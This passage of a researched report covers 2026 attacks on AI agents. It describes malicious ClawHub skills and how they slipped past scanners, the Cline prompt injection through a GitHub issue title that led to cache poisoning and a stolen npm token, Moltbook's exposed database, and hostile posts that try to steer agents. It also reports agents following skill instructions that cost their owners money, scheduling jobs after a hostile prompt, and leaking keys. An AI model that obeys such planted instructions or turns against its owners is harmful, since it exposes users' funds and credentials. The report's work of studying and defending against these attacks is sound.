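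This is fairly strong evidence that scanners raise too many alarms, but it doesn't show that only one flagged skill in 200 is malicious. The 15 were those where the whole project looked suspicious. About 4 per cent of the sample had another possible warning sign, either a poor fit between the skill and its project or a very immature project, which the researchers didn't treat as enough by itself. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged them all benign, but with a sample that small, as many as one in six flagged projects could still be malicious.

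The sample also left out ClawHub, because it hosts its own copies of skills, with no surrounding project to examine. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded directly to ClawHub, so the 0.52 per cent figure has no bearing on Koi's count. Holzbauer and colleagues also acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill.

When a store only links to skills on GitHub, an attacker can replace an abandoned project's skills with malicious ones if the old account name is available to register. The researchers found 121 skills, on Skills.sh and a similar store, that linked to seven abandoned projects exposed in this way. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. A scan on the day of publication would not have caught a later replacement. The researchers registered the account names themselves so that nobody else could.

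### What scanners miss

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, released in June, of confirmed malicious skills from OpenClaw's store, including some from ClawHavoc. Existing tools missed up to 89 per cent of the skills whose harm lay in written instructions or in the way several files worked together. That figure is the worst result on the kinds of skill that are hardest to detect, not an average.

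Their own method uses a language model to judge each skill as a whole, then runs the suspicious ones in a sandbox and records what the agent does. Nearly all the attacks they confirmed used tools that could run commands, write files, install further skills or start other processes. Read-only tools caused almost none, even though the agents used them often.

The sandboxed agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several years old, so a current model might refuse some of the instructions. The researchers also sent the agents hostile prompts, and after one such exchange, an agent using a skill for the social network Xiaohongshu scheduled ten jobs in 29 seconds, each set to repeat every minute. This shows that the skill was vulnerable to a hostile user, but not that its author was malicious. Like the earlier survey, the benchmark does not clearly separate vulnerable skills from malicious ones.

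Because malicious skills are rare, scanners can easily raise too many alarms and still miss real attacks. According to OpenClaw figures from June 2026, reported in Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA SkillSpector exposes scan gaps*, 0.31 per cent of 67,453 ClawHub skills, or about 209, were malicious. A scanner that flagged 36 per cent of the store, as VirusTotal did in March, would flag over 24,000 skills. Even if it caught all 209, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct, and users would be likely to start ignoring the warnings.

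The 0.31 per cent figure is uncertain, since the tools used to produce it agreed less than 8.5 per cent of the time. It doesn't contradict Koi's 12 per cent, because by June the store had removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns.

### How ClawHub vets skills now

ClawHub began scanning every skill in February 2026, after OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal. VirusTotal's software examines each skill's whole folder, including the instructions. The store automatically approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign. It adds a warning to suspicious skills, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans everything daily, ITDigest reports. OpenClaw's developers said at the time that the scanning was "not a silver bullet", and Trend Micro had found that VirusTotal labelled one of the password-stealing skills benign. The store also uses its own scanner, ClawScan.

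Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the store between February and May and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked. Two used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one of those had passed the automated audit. In another, the author had padded a file to 22 megabytes, which helps avoid detection because many scanners skip very large files. The company JFrog had publicly identified that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

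The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One was supposed to give advice on banks and brokerages. Whenever the owner asked a question, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the author's website and recommended them through links that earned the author a commission. The author could change the list after the store had approved the skill. The other skill had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the skill's author would buy first at the lowest price. In both cases the agent followed the skill's instructions at the expense of its owner or of later buyers. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

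In June the store added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, and a Skill Card for every skill, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*. The card shows who published a skill, what it can do, where it came from and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says the store verifies this information rather than relying on the publisher's description. The card should make it easier to notice when a skill with a familiar name comes from an unfamiliar account. It would do less against the financial adviser skill, because after the review the author could still rewrite the web page that supplied its recommendations.

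### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

Unlike ClawHub users, people who used Cline's command-line tool in February 2026 never chose a skill. Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose makers had recently celebrated five million installations. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on the project's page. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added a Claude-based bot to read each new issue and write a first reply.

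The security researcher Adnan Khan found a serious flaw in this setup within days. The software put each issue's title directly into the bot's prompt, and the bot could run shell commands, so a stranger could write a title that got the bot to run any program they chose (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, the attack worked every time.

The maintainers had limited the bot's access in other ways, so it could not change Cline's code and did not hold the credentials for publishing new versions. But it shared a cache, a store of saved files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published a trial version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the bot could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code, which could access the publishing credentials. Willison (2026) notes that keeping those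 credentials away from the bot had limited what a prompt injection could do, until the shared cache provided a way around that limit.

Unlike Hardy's compiler, which had permission to write to the billing file, Cline's bot had no permission to publish anything. The attack only required the bot to leave files where a more powerful program would trust them.

The nightly credentials could also publish production releases. Cline told Khan that these releases required a maintainer's approval, but that was a step in Cline's own process. Someone who had stolen the credentials could skip it by publishing directly to npm, the public registry from which developers install the command-line tool.

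### Seven weeks of warnings

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number.

By then someone else had noticed Khan's work. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used public archives and an AI tool to recover a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title copied tests that Khan had left in a public repository. The account that opened the issue had a name similar to that of GitHub's own automation service. It changed the title to "user error" and closed the issue about five minutes after opening it. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly release job failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering.

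Khan published his findings on 9 February. The maintainers removed the bot within 30 minutes and started replacing their credentials. The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all of them. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explained that somebody had deleted the wrong npm token, a type of access key. The management page that staff checked afterwards showed no active tokens, although the stolen one still worked.

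At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The maintainers released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The company found no unauthorised versions of its separate extensions for code editors.

### What reached users

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous legitimate release only in its version number and one added instruction, which installed the latest version of OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), by Sai Likhith of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected was probably smaller, because automated build systems also download packages and may do so repeatedly. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

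Opinions differed on how much danger those users were in. Likhith considers OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install on someone's machine because it has broad access and its gateway runs continuously in the background. Cline's post-mortem maintains that it posed no security risk. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because the installation did not start the gateway. Plate has the better argument about direct harm, since a gateway that isn't running can't receive commands. Likhith also mentions a serious login flaw, but it affected versions older than the one that Cline 2.3.0 installed. The incident is alarming because the same token could have been used to publish a release containing a password stealer.

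Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. Bargury thinks the incident was probably a demonstration, because the added software was legitimate and the same account had probed a test project another company had set up for security researchers. The link between the January issue and the February release is strong but circumstantial. Bargury could not recover the program that the bot was told to run, and Cline's post-mortem contains no record of the bot following the instruction in the issue's title. Khan calls the bot the most obvious way in but doesn't claim certainty.

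### Where a check would have stopped it

The simplest protection would have been to stop the bot from running commands. Khan recommends limiting such a bot to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needs. A hostile issue title could then have done little more than produce a strange reply. Alternatively, the maintainers could have approved each outsider's issue before the bot read it, but that would have taken up much of the time the bot was supposed to save. Cline now describes the original setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" and has removed the bot. Any replacement will have read-only access.

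The attack would also have stopped if the nightly job had not used the shared cache, because the altered files would never have reached the credentials. Builds would have taken only a few minutes longer. If the trial versions had used a separate name and separate credentials, anyone who stole them could have reached only the people who test those versions.

People also had several chances to intervene. Khan's first report arrived 27 days before the hostile issue. After the disclosure, testing whether the old token still worked would have exposed the mistake, which the management page did not show. Cline now requires this test.

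npm could have refused the release too. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases carried a cryptographic record of where and how they were built. Version 2.3.0 had none, and StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes after publication. npm accepted it anyway because the token was valid. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens, which Plate recommends to all maintainers. For users, StepSecurity suggests a waiting period of two days before installing any new version. Even a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid version 2.3.0.

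## Moltbook: who could write what the agents read

Moltbook is a discussion forum, laid out like Reddit, where only AI agents may post, comment and vote, and people may only watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and most of its members ran on OpenClaw. Reading strangers' text was the main activity there, whereas Cline's maintainers had let a bot read it to help with their queue of issues. The agents on Moltbook wrote about consciousness, swapped technical tips and announced a religion based on lobsters. Within days, newspapers around the world were covering their posts.

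Schlicht had an AI build the site. "I didn't write a single line of code," he wrote in a post quoted in Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and brought Moltbook's team into its AI laboratory. In October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to connect billions of copies of Muse, the company's own agent, in a single network. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that it is unclear what collaboration between the agents will involve.

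Moltbook is still running. On 6 June 2026 it claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, 206,839 of them with a verified human owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), a paper from February, reports that the homepage already showed more than 2.8 million, so registrations had nearly stopped by June. Far fewer agents were ever active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counts about 185,000, which made over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for its first 40 days and found that 92.7 per cent of the agents that had posted or commented at least five times had gone silent by the end.

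### How an agent joined

To join, an owner sent the agent a link to an instruction file on Moltbook's website. Willison (2026) describes what followed in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The agent created an account and sent back a link, and the owner claimed the account by posting on X. The agent also added an instruction to its heartbeat list to fetch a second file from Moltbook about every four hours and follow the instructions in it.

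Agents therefore read both other members' posts and a checklist that Moltbook could rewrite at any time. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the checklist with the agents' behaviour. Around 1 March, Moltbook added a line against posting just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. The researchers had only four days of data after the change, but such a large drop suggests that a few words on one web page could change what a large share of the members did. General advice had much less effect. The site had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but they mostly ignored this until upvoting became a step in the checklist.

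On 30 January, two days after the launch, Willison warned that all these agents depended on Moltbook's owner staying honest and on nobody breaking into the site. By the next day, two groups of security researchers had found that anyone could get into its database.

### The open database

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. Any visitor to a site built this way can find the key to its database, which is harmless as long as the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so the public key gave access to the whole database.

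Jamieson O'Reilly, who had faked the download count on ClawHub, showed the problem to reporters, and 404 Media made it public on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. O'Reilly had already written to Schlicht about a different flaw, and said Schlicht had answered that he would "just give everything to AI". O'Reilly said two short database commands would have protected the agents' keys.

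The cloud security company Wiz independently found the same gap. Its researchers could read about 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of those conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services, so Moltbook's mistake also endangered OpenAI accounts.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. By 23:29 Moltbook had closed the tables that held the agents' tokens and the owners' details. At 00:13 on 1 February it did the same for private messages, votes and follows. At 00:31 Wiz discovered that anyone could still rewrite posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. Wiz then found more open tables, including one with about 29,000 email addresses of people waiting for a developer product. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00, a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. It also took the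 site offline for a time and reset every agent's token.

### Why writing was worse than reading

Wiz considers the ability to change posts a far greater risk than the leak. An altered post could affect every agent that read it, while a stolen email address or key mainly harms its owner.

Anyone who joined Moltbook could post a hostile instruction, but it would appear under an unknown name with no votes. Someone with write access could insert the same instruction into an already popular post by a well-known agent. Agents would receive it the same way as everything else they read on the site. The leaked tokens gave attackers a similar power, because anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

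A token gave control only of an agent's Moltbook account, so 404 Media's headline about control over any agent could mislead. The token did not give access to the owner's computer, where the agent ran with the owner's files and passwords. To get that access, an attacker would have had to write something that the agent read and obeyed.

The confirmed uses of the gap were all harmless. 404 Media changed O'Reilly's account with his permission. Wiz replaced the text of one post with a notice about its test, and could not restore the original because Moltbook's fix had by then blocked its access. Neither reports any malicious use, but malicious edits could have gone unnoticed. Anyone who found the key during the site's first four days could have edited posts, and an edited post would have looked like any other. Hostile posts did appear on Moltbook, but their authors could publish them without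 access to the database.

### Who was behind the accounts

The database also linked agents to their owners. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and Wiz concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The average may be misleading, because a few people registering very large numbers of accounts would raise it a great deal even if most owners had a single agent. Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register accounts, and Neowin reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz found it possible to create more than 400,000.

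Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost the reverse when they examined agents' profiles. The profiles were linked to 106,916 accounts on X, and only eight of those accounts had more than one agent. This doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that there were no bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that 31 per cent of an early group of 22,020 agents had names that differed from at least two others only by a number or an ending such as "bot". The number of people behind the active agents is still unknown.

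A person could post to Moltbook without an agent by sending the same web request an agent would send, and the post would appear as an agent's. Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

This became a public dispute because some readers took the strangest posts as signs of machine consciousness or of a plot against humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress escapes human control. But Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either could be traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

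### Li's timing test

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate the two kinds of author by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will prompt an agent at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean allowed Li to compare accounts that post hourly with accounts that post daily.

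Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, and the second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours for both.

- **The regular account.** Its gaps differ from the mean by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squares of these add up to 2. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of gaps) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.82 hours. The coefficient is 0.82 ÷ 4, or about 0.2.
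- **The irregular account.** Its gaps differ from the mean by −3, −3, −3 and 9, and the squares add up to 108. The standard deviation is 6 hours, and the coefficient is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced and 29.9 per cent were undecided.

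Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none was clearly autonomous. The accounts that first wrote about consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing. The first to post a manifesto against humanity scored 0.88, in the undecided range. But such posts became seven times rarer after the shutdown, which Li takes as a sign that people had been prompting them. The phrase "my human", which many readers found striking, came from a list of suggested topics in Moltbook's instructions.

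### What the timing can and cannot establish

Gaps between posts can be uneven for many reasons besides human involvement. An agent may wake on schedule and find nothing worth posting, or its owner may close the laptop overnight. Moltbook's shutdown could also have caused uneven gaps, but Li describes no correction for it, only the removal of gaps shorter than a second. If an account posted every four hours except during the shutdown, its gaps might be 4, 4, 4 and 44 hours. The mean would be 14, the standard deviation 20 and the coefficient of variation 1.43, so Li's test would class this regular agent as human-influenced. Moltbook also shortened the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, midway through Li's study period, which would make an agent that followed the recommendation look irregular.

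Zerhoudi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accounts with irregular timing can be automated. Of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing. Yet these accounts were too active to be run by hand. Their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers did not repeat Li's test exactly, because they counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts.

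Regular gaps between posts are better evidence of automation, but a simple script with no language model can produce them too. Li found mostly autonomous accounts in one group of posts about minting a cryptocurrency token. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe such posts as automated spam and found that they made up 64 per cent of Moltbook's largest forum.

Li had no accounts of known authorship to check the classification against directly. It showed no relation to the accounts' promotional language or their owners' X profiles. Li therefore relied on the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that people returned first. But another passage attributes a surge of regular accounts in the first days after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before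 people did. The paper also describes a 44-hour shutdown but gives start and end times that are 68 hours apart, apparently because the start is a day too early.

Li used keywords to find who first posted each viral theme, a method that can pick out the wrong person. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and its author may have had nothing to do with the theme's later spread. Interest in manifestos might also have faded in a week without any shutdown.

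Li acknowledges several of these limits, including that the test could not classify the 82 per cent of accounts with fewer than five posts, and warns that a study finished in under three weeks may contain errors. The paper gives good reason not to treat a viral post as spontaneous machine behaviour. The 54.8 per cent figure is much less reliable, and people should not quote it as the share of Moltbook that humans wrote.

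Speed is a more reliable sign of a machine than rhythm. Lewis (2026) found in *Autoreflection* that an account called Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person could not have typed it that quickly, but could have told the agent what to write about.

### A puzzle that machines find easy

In late February Moltbook began asking posters to prove they were AIs. It used a reverse CAPTCHA, a test that programs pass more easily than people. Before a new post or comment became public, the poster had to solve an arithmetic problem written as a story and broken up with stray symbols, which a language model can read almost at once but a person reads more slowly. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent had five minutes to answer and was suspended after ten failures.

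A correct answer to the arithmetic puzzle shows that the poster probably had access to a language model, but not who chose the words of the post. An owner can dictate a post to an agent and let the agent solve the puzzle. Someone without an agent can have a script send the puzzle to a chatbot. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around Moltbook's verification to run large spam and prompt injection campaigns.

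The puzzle did not reduce spam either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent in the week after the puzzle's introduction. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase.

### What "autonomous" can mean here

*When Agents Talk* argues that Moltbook's agents were not fully autonomous even when nobody was prompting them, because their owners had written the files that set their personalities and posting rules. It compares the agents to programmable personas, which probably overstates the owners' control. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a forum that matched their profile, although a short profile is only a rough guide to an owner's full instructions.

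An ordinary post had several sources. The owner had decided that the agent should join, Moltbook's checklist prompted it to look for something to say, other members' posts suggested a subject, and the model generated the words. Calling such a post "autonomous" can reasonably mean that no person asked for it or approved it before it appeared, but not that the agent acted free of human influence. Nobody can reliably identify which posts meet even the weaker definition.

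A post that persuades an agent to send its owner's keys to a stranger does the same harm whether a person, a script or another agent wrote it. A human author may well be more dangerous, because a person can choose a target and keep rewording the request until it works. Tran (2026) warns in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the attacker may inherit all of an agent's permissions. Moltbook also let an attacker address thousands of agents at once while their owners were away.

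## Moltbook: what hostile posts did to the agents that read them

Attackers posted hidden instructions for agents on Moltbook within three days of its launch, and by mid-February researchers had counted thousands of malicious posts. The effects of those posts are much harder to determine, because anyone could read what an agent wrote on the platform, but only its owner could see which files it opened or commands it ran.

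### How much hostile content there was

Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, began recording Moltbook's public posts within days of its launch and published their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* on 31 January 2026. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) and *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) draw on their archive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues collected posts themselves for *Humans welcome to observe* (2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues and the firm 10a Labs, which published *When Agents Talk*, also collected posts themselves.

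| Study | Period (2026) | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 28–31 January | 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments | Prompt injections aimed at agents | 506 |
| Jiang and colleagues | To 31 January | 44,376 posts | Malicious posts | 633 (1.43%) |
| Manik and Wang | Early snapshot, no dates given | 39,026 posts | Wording that could prompt action | 7,173 (18.4%) |
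| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Text matching patterns for seven kinds of attack | 15,915 matches |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January–13 February | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts | 3,378 (1.48%) |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 2,494,810 posts and comments | Malicious posts and comments | 179,136 (7.2%) |

Manik and Wang's percentage is the highest because they counted every post containing a word or phrase typical of instructions, such as "run", "should" or "how to", whether or not it was an attack. A post saying that new members should introduce themselves would count. The result shows that agents often gave each other advice, and Manik and Wang say that their list does not detect harmful intent. Their 18.4 per cent is easily confused with a figure from 10a Labs, which classed 18.28 per cent of posts as harmful. Most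 of those posts were manipulative or insulting, and only the 1.48 per cent in the table were malicious.

Jiang and colleagues defined malicious posts as those with explicit ill intent, such as scams, leaks of private information and instructions for abuse. Two people labelled 381 posts, and a language model then labelled the whole collection, matching the human labels on 92 per cent of the sample. 10a Labs also used a language model, with nearly the same definition, and had a security specialist review the posts it flagged as malicious. The two teams found almost the same percentage of malicious posts over different periods, so about 1.5 per cent is the best available estimate for Moltbook's first weeks.

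Zerhoudi and colleagues got a figure nearly five times as high with a cruder method. They took the posts that Jiang and colleagues had labelled and represented each one as a point, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together. They summarised each label by 20 typical points and gave every new text the label of the nearest one. The 633 malicious posts therefore got as many typical points as the 32,399 safe ones, which makes it easy to overcount a rare label. Among posts about money, the malicious share was 6 per cent in Jiang's data and 48 per cent in Zerhoudi's. Moltbook had more cryptocurrency spam in February, but the method probably also mistook many ordinary posts about tokens for scams.

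Riegler and Gautam's count of 506 covers only prompt injections, and their sample had fewer than half the posts that Jiang and colleagues found for the same period. The count missed many hostile posts. 10a Labs found 1,884 posts from 31 January alone that imitated system messages and told readers to upvote or follow an account. All came from two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator.

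The same two accounts also posted a slogan ending "No more humans" 5,295 times that day, including 4,999 times in one minute, at 16:06 UTC. Jiang and colleagues rated two thirds of the posts from that hour as harmful, presumably because of these posts. Any percentage for Moltbook's first days depends heavily on whether the sample includes that minute.

### What the attackers wanted

Besides posts seeking votes, 10a Labs describes malicious posts that offered skills from unknown sources, asked for the keys to owners' accounts, or presented a stranger's program as a routine setup step. One post was a guide to becoming a citizen of an agents' government. According to 10a Labs, the guide's software stole keys from the owner's computer and added the computer to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Another post offered free use of Claude Opus 4.5 through a stranger's server, which would have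 let the stranger read every prompt and alter every answer.

Not all the malicious posts targeted agents in this way. The two largest groups were a trading-signal scam and false predictions of the collapse of civilisation, each from just two accounts. Riegler and Gautam attribute 61 per cent of one type of injection to a single actor. In Zerhoudi's much larger collection, ten of 30,528 authors produced a fifth of the content rated toxic, manipulative or malicious. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes Riegler as saying that people had instructed the worst agents to behave that way. This fits Li's finding that people were behind much of Moltbook's viral content.

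Zhang and colleagues classed 61.5 per cent of their matches as "API injection" (apparently text imitating requests to Moltbook's own software), 31.9 per cent as social engineering and 3.7 per cent as conventional prompt injection. They consider social engineering the most effective technique, partly because attack posts scored six times as high as other posts on average.

This average is not good evidence that the attacks persuaded anyone. Four posts, most of them urging agents to seek autonomy, together had almost 2.8 million points. Even if all 15,915 matches were separate posts, those four would account for more than half the total score. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Another post from the same days described a flaw in the voting system and included code to exploit it, so scripts may well have cast most of these votes.

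Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes how individual attackers tried to attract readers. Zenity Labs is the research team of Zenity, which sells security for agents. In one case, an account claimed that its owner abused it and that it would publish the owner's cryptocurrency key in revenge. Agents that went on to read its other posts found a prompt injection telling them to create a skill that could transfer funds without asking their owners. Another post included a claim that it was already popular, and agents that believed this upvoted it. The researchers had not verified whether any of the attacks succeeded.

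### What the agents replied

Some agents recognised these attacks and warned others in the comments, in one case with a detailed analysis. Zhang and colleagues classed 7.5 per cent of the responses to attack posts as defensive, meaning warnings or reports, and 4.9 per cent as compliant. Another 17 per cent discussed the post as an interesting idea, and the rest were neutral.

A compliant reply does not show that the agent did anything on its owner's machine. A language model can claim to have installed a program when it has not, and an agent can send its owner's keys to a stranger without mentioning it. A reply proves obedience only when the reply itself is what the attacker wanted. One post in the data tested for obedience this way, with a hidden instruction to answer with a particular word, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many agents did so.

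The percentages also count replies rather than agents, so a few very active accounts could have determined much of the result. One account wrote 31,740 of the 345,580 comments in the data, and about half of all comments were exact copies of a template. Zhang and colleagues see the philosophical replies as a sign of weakness, because the agents treated an attack as a topic for debate. But an agent that debates a manifesto about machine liberation has not necessarily done anything unsafe, and might still refuse to act on it.

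Manik and Wang found that replies to posts containing instructions were more often cautionary than replies to other posts, which they interpret as an early form of social regulation. They identified cautionary replies by keywords too, so a comment calling an investment "risky" could count as one.

Even a good warning on Moltbook helps only agents that read the comments before acting on the post, and it does little to stop the post from spreading. Jiang and colleagues found that agents consistently voted down posts that openly asked for something unsafe. But the ten accounts that produced the most harmful content in Zerhoudi's data received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

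### Keys and passwords in public posts

Agents also published what looked like their owners' secrets. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,497 posts and 2.2 million comments from 27 January to 7 February and removed personal information before releasing them. Their software masked 48 keys for online services, 140 passwords and seven seed phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a cryptocurrency wallet. These were on public pages that search engines could index, unlike the private messages that Moltbook's open database exposed.

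Zhang and colleagues found 572 apparent keys in a much smaller collection, but they searched for a wider range of formats than Brach and colleagues, who looked only for OpenAI-style keys. Both numbers count text that matched a pattern, which may not be a real secret. The password search, for example, masked whatever followed the word "password" and a separator, so a line reading "password: required" could have counted.

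Zerhoudi and colleagues tested some of the credentials they found but confirmed none as valid. Some were already several days old when tested, so their owners may have cancelled them by then, and the researchers had no way to check many of the others. Some of the secrets may also have been fake, since attackers used the promise of a key as bait, as the account with the supposedly abusive owner shows. It is also unclear how many agents leaked a secret because another post asked for it, since a careless agent could also leak one while describing its own setup.

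### A thousand visitors to a harmless link

Researchers at Zenity Labs tried to measure what agents did, as well as what they wrote, in an experiment described in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. The researchers, named in The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* as Stav Cohen and Joao Donato, published posts linking to a website they controlled, which recorded each visit but did nothing harmful. They used only features available to any member, so they didn't need to exploit the flaw in Moltbook's database.

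The researchers' main difficulty was getting agents to see their posts. The list of popular posts had hardly changed for weeks, so a new post could reach agents only through the list of recent ones. Cryptocurrency spam pushed it off the top of that list within minutes, but most agents checked in every half hour. The first post, written by hand, got five upvotes, several comments and a few visits to the website. When the researchers published it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplicate posting. A reworded version got no votes or comments.

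The researchers then tested agents in a laboratory, using a saved list of recent Moltbook posts. They replaced one post with their own and had the agents read the list from Zenity's server. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. For each version of the post, the researchers recorded whether the agents ignored it, voted, commented or opened its link.

The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or voted down posts that pushed hard for attention. Non-English posts also did worse. The most successful posts told a story, such as an account of auditing a network of agents, and often ended with an open question. Mentioning heartbeats, skills or agent settings also helped, perhaps because those words were already in the agents' context. Zenity gives no success rates for these differences, so their size is unclear.

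For the live campaign, the researchers chose the idea of a "mesh" that would help agents coordinate. They created several accounts and waited until the limits on new members relaxed and each account could post every 30 minutes. An automated system wrote a different version each time to avoid the ban on duplicates, and the accounts upvoted one another's posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity's own accounts, and 19 comments from other members.

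In less than a week, the website recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses, Germany for 72 and the United Kingdom for 33. Other agents began publishing variations of the posts without being asked to. Zenity cites three examples but doesn't say whether they kept the original link, so the examples show that the idea spread, but not that an instruction could copy itself from agent to agent.

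### Why a visit is not a takeover

In another account of the campaign, Zenity reports lower totals of over 900 endpoints and over 1,400 requests, again in more than 70 countries and in under a week. It doesn't explain the difference. The number of visits per address is almost the same in both accounts, so the lower totals may come from an earlier reading of the same log. The researchers may also have removed some visitors they did not consider agents. The evidence supports only an approximate figure, about a thousand addresses.

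Zenity calls each address an "agent endpoint", but an address may not correspond to one agent. An agent on a laptop may appear under several addresses as its owner moves between networks, and several agents on one rented server may share an address. Some visitors may not have been agents, because people could also read Moltbook and several research teams were running software that copied its posts. Zenity says its map includes only agents that followed the links, but does not describe how it told them apart from other visitors.

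The experiment also had no comparison, such as a second tracked link in a dull post without any persuasion, to show how many agents open links anyway. The researchers did not know how many agents had read the posts, so they could not calculate what share had followed the link. On the busiest day in Zhang's data, which is from early February, 10,037 agents were active. If each address was one agent, Zenity reached about a tenth of that number.

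Zenity describes the visitors as agents it had managed to "manipulate" and warns that an attacker could have included far more harmful instructions, but the agents would not necessarily have obeyed them. Opening a link in an interesting post is part of using a discussion forum, and many owners would not object to it. A model that opens every link it sees may still refuse to send away a password. In Zenity's tests, the agents mostly ignored the posts that looked like attacks.

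An agent that opens a link still reveals the address of its machine or network to the attacker, which would help in searching for exposed gateways. It also loads a page of the attacker's choosing into its context, and a page can hold much more text than a post. HiddenLayer's researchers had shown that such a page could lead an OpenClaw agent to rewrite its own task list. If one in a hundred of Zenity's visitors had obeyed a page like that, an attacker would have gained control of about ten agents, and if half had, about 500. The experiment doesn't show what share would have obeyed.

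### Influence without a measure of harm

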